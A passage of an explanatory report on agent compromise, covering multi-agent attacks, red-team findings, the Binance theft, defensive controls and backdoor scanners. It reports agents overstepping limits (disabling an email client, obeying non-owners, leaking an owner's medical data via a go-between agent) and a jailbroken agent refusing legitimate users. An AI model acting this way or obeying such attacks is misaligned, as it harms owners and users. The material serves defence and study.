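The agent that posted the warning served the attacker's aim, but there is no sign that it lost its guardrails or that its standing instructions changed, so this is closer to goal hijacking than to full compromise. Most of the other agents probably just repeated and embellished a false claim.

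In the fourth attack, the attacker used one agent as an unwitting go-between to get information from another. The attacker told the first agent that it was an "onboarding buddy" for the second and should ask about the second agent's setup and report back. The go-between wrote its own friendly questions and didn't mention the attacker. Over five messages, the second agent disclosed its owner's disability accommodation, medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact, and the go-between sent these details to the attacker.

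The go-between relayed a harmful request during what looked like an ordinary task. Microsoft Research also distinguishes this method from system compromise because it works through normal communication. The second agent failed to protect private data, but no attacker had taken it over. Checking either agent for altered instructions would probably reveal nothing, so an investigator would have to trace the messages between them.

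Even a direct conversation can lead an agent into a bad decision without compromising it. Huang and colleagues tested this with a simulated sale of coffee beans in which the seller valued each bean at $4, so any lower price meant a loss. When GPT-5.1 played both sides for 1,000 rounds without special tactics, every deal benefited both. The researchers then gave the buyer odd tactics generated from Wikipedia articles, such as citing a fictitious treaty that capped the price at $2, and the seller accepted some deals at a loss. The seller had not been compromised, since its instructions and model were unchanged, so an owner can't infer a takeover from a bad outcome alone.

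### Signs of resistance

Some agents on Microsoft Research's platform refused to cooperate. One told the fake auditors that "a chorus is not a credential". Another began posting frequent warnings about suspicious content, although its system prompt contained only a general instruction to protect its owner's private data.

A third agent wrote a manifesto on privacy that became one of the platform's top posts. Other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had previously succeeded. This suggests that resistance can spread through a network, as attacks can. However, Microsoft Research does not report success rates from before and after the manifesto or describe a comparison group of agents that had not seen it, so the agents might have become more cautious for other reasons, including their experience of the earlier attacks.

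The influence of popular posts is also a weakness, because an attacker who can make a post popular could use it to spread worse habits. The false warning spread through the same forum and votes.

### Agents that can rewrite their own instructions

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) reported a smaller test of agents with much more freedom. (It is a different paper from the similarly titled November survey by Truong-Le and colleagues.) Twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with six agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. All six used the OpenClaw framework, and each had its own virtual machine, stored memory, and access to email and the chat service Discord.

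The agents could run any command on their machines, in some cases with administrator rights. They could also edit their own instruction files, which OpenClaw put into the model's context at every turn. One conversation could therefore change how an agent behaved in all later ones, as the refusal scenario requires.

Across eleven cases, Shapira and colleagues report that agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, carried out destructive actions and spread unsafe practices to one another. They also report partial takeover of a system, the finding closest to agent compromise. Some agents shared libellous claims with other agents, but passing on a harmful message does not require a takeover.

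Cases where an agent obeys a stranger are harder to classify. The agent acts on unauthorised instructions, but Microsoft's definition requires an attacker, and not every request in the study was hostile. In another case, an agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its entire email client to try to keep something confidential. It did not reliably check that the information was gone. Shapira and colleagues classify this as a disproportionate response. The agent lost its email service, but the harm came from its poor choice of action, and it is not clear that a takeover was involved.

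The study also includes failed attacks. Agents refused to help with email spoofing, resisted a social engineering attempt and coordinated with one another over a suspicious request.

These cases show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. They are also weaker evidence of spread without human help than Microsoft Research's relay message, because people initiated most of the agents' actions and the scheduled tasks meant to let the agents act alone often failed to run.

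### Twelve months of tests on deployed systems

Microsoft's red team has tested systems already in use. In its summary of twelve months of this work, Microsoft reports that in several engagements, a single outside input led to a complete attack, with no human involvement after someone had started the agent. These attacks included data theft and movement into other systems. Human approval often failed to stop the red team's attacks.

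Session context contamination and attacks that escalated gradually were "highly effective and difficult to detect". Detecting them requires analysis of the whole session, which most of the tested systems lacked.

Many of the most damaging attacks also depended on technical details of the target, such as the names of its tools or the structure of its system prompt. The testers often obtained these details by asking the agent for them. An agent that reveals such details makes a later takeover easier, even if it has not yet been taken over.

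Microsoft describes the frequency of its findings in words, such as "high frequency", without giving counts or the number of systems tested. The complete attacks probably included compromised agents, but an attacker can also steal data through an agent that merely passes it on, so the number of complete attacks would not show how often agents were compromised. The frequencies also depend on the methods the testers chose, and criminals may use different ones.

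Microsoft says the engagements confirmed some of the predictions behind the first version and falsified others. It does not say which, so the agent compromise entry could belong to either group.

### The Binance theft

Attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help steal about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange in October 2026. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. The attackers got malware onto an engineer's computer through a coding test in a fake job interview. On 20 October they used that computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transactions.

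Muncaster (2026) reports in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* that Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques. The company has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

The word "compromised" does not establish agent compromise in Microsoft's sense. The published details do not show that the attackers changed the tool's instructions or model, or even that the tool was an agent. The attackers may have used the tool just as the engineer could have, with his access. If the tool was an agent, such use would be closer to action abuse than to agent compromise.

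In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues that the tool was the only new element in the attack. Every other step was conventional, he says, and "none of it required a model". He calls the attack the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what attackers can do with a victim's own AI tools. That question matters even if the attackers never altered the tool, because a tool with access to colleagues' computers is useful to anyone who can log in to it.

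## Which controls prevent or limit agent compromise

Version 1 of the taxonomy lists no mitigations in its agent compromise entry. Bryan and colleagues instead describe seven areas of control for the whole taxonomy and leave developers to work out which ones apply to each failure. The last column of this table is therefore inferred from how each control works.

| Control area | What Microsoft proposes | Likely role against agent compromise |
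|---|---|---|
| Identity | A unique identifier for each agent, with its own permissions and a record of its actions | Limits damage and helps to reveal a takeover |
| Memory hardening | Boundaries between kinds of memory, minimal read and write access, live monitoring, and a way to correct entries | Prevents takeover through memory and helps to undo it |
| Control of the execution flow | Fixed rules that force security checks to run and restrict tools and data in certain situations | Limits damage, and prevents a takeover if a rule protects the agent's instructions |
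| Environment isolation | Access only to the data, screen elements and surroundings that the agent needs | Limits damage |
| User-interface design | Enough information for users to give informed consent and audit the system | Reveals a takeover, and limits damage if the user rejects an action |
| Logging and monitoring | Activity records that allow timely detection | Reveals a takeover |
| Controls on indirect prompt injection | Less trust in outside data, and techniques that separate data from instructions | Prevents takeover through outside content |

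The seven areas on the list don't include checks on the model an agent runs on, although Microsoft's definition includes hostile models. They also don't deal specifically with jailbreaks that a user types directly.

The last control in the table addresses the most reliable way to compromise an agent, but one simple form of it, telling the model to treat text in documents as untrusted data, is weak. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of memory poisoning, found that such instructions worked inconsistently across models and held up poorly against attackers who adapted to them.

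### The refusal scenario

In the whitepaper's scenario, one user's jailbreak changes an agent's instructions, and the agent then refuses the next user's request. Controls on indirect prompt injection would not have helped, because the attacker wrote to the agent directly. Limiting the agent's access to outside systems would not have helped either, because the agent can refuse a request without that access.

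The most direct fix is to stop one user's message from changing how the agent treats other people. Memory hardening could do this by storing each user's preferences separately, so that the attacker could only make the agent refuse the attacker's own requests. This separation barely limits a personal assistant, but it interferes more with a help-desk agent that is supposed to apply what it learned from one customer to the next.

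A stricter option is a fixed rule that lets only an administrator change the agent's instructions. The agent then can't improve its own instructions, and every change has to wait for the administrator.

The remaining controls would shorten the failure. A sudden rise in refusals is easy to monitor, and a log of changes to the instructions would let the owner restore the earlier version. If the attacker had instead told the agent to copy every request to an outside address, blocking unknown addresses would have stopped the copying. Protecting the instructions works against both attacks, but the right way to limit the damage depends on what the attacker wants.

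### What it costs to lock an agent's files

Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, studied agents that run on the user's own machine and keep their memory, instructions and configuration in ordinary files. They tested whether the operating system, Linux, could block, detect or undo changes to those files after an attacker had compromised the agent. The test agent was a lightweight implementation modelled on OpenClaw.

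Five settings were tested against six ways of altering the agent's main memory file. Two read-only settings blocked three and four of the six, respectively. Three stronger mechanisms (an "immutable" flag on the file, and the access-control tools AppArmor and Landlock) blocked all six, but they also blocked an update that the operator had approved, because at the operating-system level both kinds of change were writes by the same account to the same file.

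The detection test used 55 attack runs and 60 ordinary runs. The table shows six of the nine detectors compared. Some detectors could classify only some of the runs, so the totals differ.

| Detector | Attack runs detected | Ordinary runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE, which compares files before and after a run | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco, which applies fixed rules to system activity | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
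| STIDE, which looks for unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN, which models the links between processes and files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| A statistical model of the size and timing of writes, fitted to each kind of work | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| A decision tree using similar data | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

AIDE flagged all 32 ordinary runs in which the agent changed its own files and none of the 28 in which it did not, so it was detecting file changes rather than attacks. The decision tree raised few false alarms, but it could assess only 23 of the 55 attacks. If the 32 it could not assess count as misses, it caught 27% of the attacks.

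Recovery worked better. Backups that the agent could not reach restored the files in every test, even after an attack that destroyed all the backups it could reach, including those under its own account. But a restore discards any legitimate changes made since the backup, and somebody has to work out when the compromise began to choose a clean copy.

The false-alarm rates are rough, because the 60 ordinary runs repeat 20 tasks and the four kinds of work are not a sample of real use. The blocking result should generalise better, since any policy based only on who is writing to which file will treat the two updates alike. Chen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, making updates a separate step, for example with a trusted program that approves them, or giving memory and instructions different permissions. Separate permissions suit the refusal scenario, since the agent could keep taking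 notes but not rewrite its instructions.

### What identity checks can do

Version 1 of the taxonomy recommends giving each agent an identifier, and version 2 adds a way to verify it. Microsoft now advises owners of high-risk systems to give each agent cryptographic credentials when they create it and to attach a verifiable identity to every message between agents. An orchestrator should never grant extra permissions based on an agent's self-declared role.

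Checking each agent's unique credentials stops agent impersonation, because a newly added agent called "security_agent" would not have the real one's credentials. It also stops a compromised agent from claiming another agent's permissions, as in inter-agent trust escalation.

Identity checks don't stop agent compromise, because a compromised agent keeps its valid credentials. If an attacker takes over the malware-detection agent in a security-monitoring system and makes it declare an infected file clean, the verdict passes every identity check because it does come from that agent.

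Chen and colleagues compared 21 attacks in which the model itself had made the malicious change with 21 matching clean runs. In all 42 cases, they could name the file concerned and trace the activity to the agent, but this did not help distinguish the attacks from normal work.

Giving each agent its own identity still helps indirectly. With separate accounts, the owner can deny the malware agent permission to disconnect computers, and an investigator who finds one false verdict can look up every other verdict from that agent. Neither is possible when all the agents share an account.

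Narrow permissions protect less when the agent's job is broad. The email assistant in Microsoft's memory-poisoning experiment needed to read and send email, and the attack used only those abilities. A rule against sending mail outside the company would have stopped the leak, but would also have prevented the assistant from answering customers on its own.

### Two untested remedies for memory

After the email-assistant experiment, Bryan and colleagues proposed two remedies. The whitepaper reports no test of either.

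Authenticated memorisation requires outside authentication or validation before the agent stores anything. In the experiment, the agent could have asked the user whether to save an instruction to forward emails about code to an unfamiliar address. Most users would probably refuse. But if the agent asked about every new memory, users would soon click "yes" out of habit, and they would lose much of the convenience of an agent that decides for itself what to remember. The agent could ask less often by checking only memories that come from outside senders and contain instructions, but it would then need a reliable way to recognise them.

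Contextual validation checks a memory's relevance and accuracy after the agent retrieves it and before it affects an action. A relevance check would not have exposed this attack, because the planted instruction concerned emails about code and the assistant retrieved it for exactly those emails. An accuracy check is also hard to apply, since an instruction is neither true nor false. Checking whether the user gave the instruction would be more useful, but that requires a record of where each memory came from.

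### Version 2's other mitigations

Besides verified identity, Microsoft added three mitigations in June 2026. Its post gives no results for any of the new defences.

Supply chain security addresses takeover through tools and other outside components. Microsoft tells owners to list everything an agent depends on, including its plugins, MCP servers, prompt templates and tool descriptions. It also tells them to verify the signature and origin of plugins and servers before installation, scan tool descriptions for hidden instructions, pin each tool definition to a known version and watch for changes. Pinning only works if the agent verifies what it receives, as the Plugin4Shell flaw showed. Microsoft's advice covers "every external component", which should include downloaded models, though its examples don't mention them. These measures don't address hidden instructions in an ordinary email.

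Stronger human approval limits the damage whatever route the attacker took. The new advice responds to how the red team got past approval steps. The system should break a compound action into parts before asking for approval, and fixed code should decide when to ask. Actions that are hard to reverse or that affect many people should require stricter approval. The system should also base each approval request on the underlying tool call rather than on the agent's description. In the email experiment, the user would then have seen a request to send a thread to an outside address, however the agent described it. An unusual number of requests should also trigger an alarm.

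In the whitepaper's scenario, requiring approval for changes to the agent's instructions could have helped one step before the second user's refusal. Approval would not have prevented the refusal itself, since refusing is not an action that anyone approves.

The third mitigation, session hardening, addresses instructions that enter the agent's context during a long session. The system records where each piece of context came from, keeps trusted instructions apart from retrieved content, watches for unusual build-up of context and limits how much outside material can influence a session. Chen and colleagues cite a related design, CaMeL, which restricts how untrusted data can affect a program's flow. Limiting the influence of outside material hinders agents whose job is to read a lot of it, such as research assistants. Session hardening also has to cover memory, or an instruction could return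 in a later session as one of the agent's own notes.

Microsoft warns that supply chain security and verified identity are architectural decisions and are hard to add after deployment. Approval requests are easier to change later, so the owner of an existing system might reasonably start with them.

### Scanning a model for a backdoor

The controls so far do little to show whether the model itself is compromised. One option is to screen the training data, but the guardrail models that Boisvert and colleagues tried missed most poisoned examples. Another is to scan the finished model, using a tool such as the scanner Microsoft announced in February 2026. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) explains how that scanner works. The scanner needs the model's files, but it does not require knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance.

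Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and the scanner relies on this. It gives the model only the marker that comes just before a user's message and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Many of these outputs reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then finds strings that recur across the outputs and scores each one as a possible trigger.

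Part of the score comes from attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the prompt draw very little on the trigger. For a candidate string $x$ placed before an ordinary prompt $p$, the scanner computes

$$L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) = \beta \cdot \frac{1}{(N-X)X} \sum_{i=X+1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{X} \bar{A}_{ij}$$

Here $X$ is the number of tokens in the candidate, $N$ is the number in the candidate and prompt together, $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the average attention from token $i$ to token $j$, and $\beta$ weights this part of the score. A low value suggests a trigger. The other two parts measure whether the candidate makes the model's output more predictable and whether it changes the output sharply. The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In one very small model,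 a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of around 20%. On a harder task, where the backdoor made the model write insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger in most of the six models.

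Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss other kinds of backdoor. An agent that always runs the same command when triggered would be close to a fixed response, although the tests used a fixed sentence and insecure code rather than an agent's actions. The scanner cannot examine a model that the owner can reach only through a provider's interface, and it detects backdoors but does not remove them.

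An outside test raises doubts about whether the scanner can detect triggers that are a topic rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 samples from a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter was related to the backdoor. The test used a single sampling setting and checked only the scanner's starting assumption, so it doesn't give a detection rate for the full method.

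Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters and tested four ways of recovering the triggers, not including Microsoft's. None reliably exposed every backdoor. The best method tried some 24,000 candidate tokens and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. It found the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had included the real trigger among the candidates, which a defender could not count on doing. Many of the backdoored models also became easier to jailbreak in general, which could warn an owner even if the trigger is not found.

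### Detecting edited neurons

An attacker who edits a model's weights directly may leave no poisoned training examples for Microsoft's February scanner to extract. *Lazare, veni foras*, a paper by Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, therefore looks for traces in the weights. It uses 114 edited versions of three models and 103 unedited public models.

They first asked two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to audit each model separately. The auditors could inspect the weights and run the model for up to two hours, but they had no clean copy for comparison.

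| Auditor | Models | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

When either auditor flagged a model, it was nearly always right. The auditors were less useful for confirming that a model was clean, because Astra never declared one clean and Opus cleared 47 of the edited models.

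The researchers also trained a simple classifier on five measurements of the weights in a model's last layer. In a test on 66 models, it detected 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). All the edited models were made from the same three originals with the same method, so the detection rate may be lower for other edits.

The false alarms would matter a great deal on a public site that hosts models. If one of 1,000 models had such an edit, the classifier would probably catch it but would also flag about 97 clean ones. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate further, and it would be useful to compare the model with the original it is said to derive from. Zeng and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, whereas this kind of backdoor changes a few of them a lot.

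They also recommend signed records of a model's origin and later changes. A signature shows who signed the model and whether anyone has altered it since, but it can't show that the model was safe to begin with. The owner has to repeat the check after installation, in case an attacker replaces the model later. If a backdoor gets through, the agent's permissions limit what it can do, so Zeng and colleagues advise against giving the agent access to credentials and production systems unless its work requires them.
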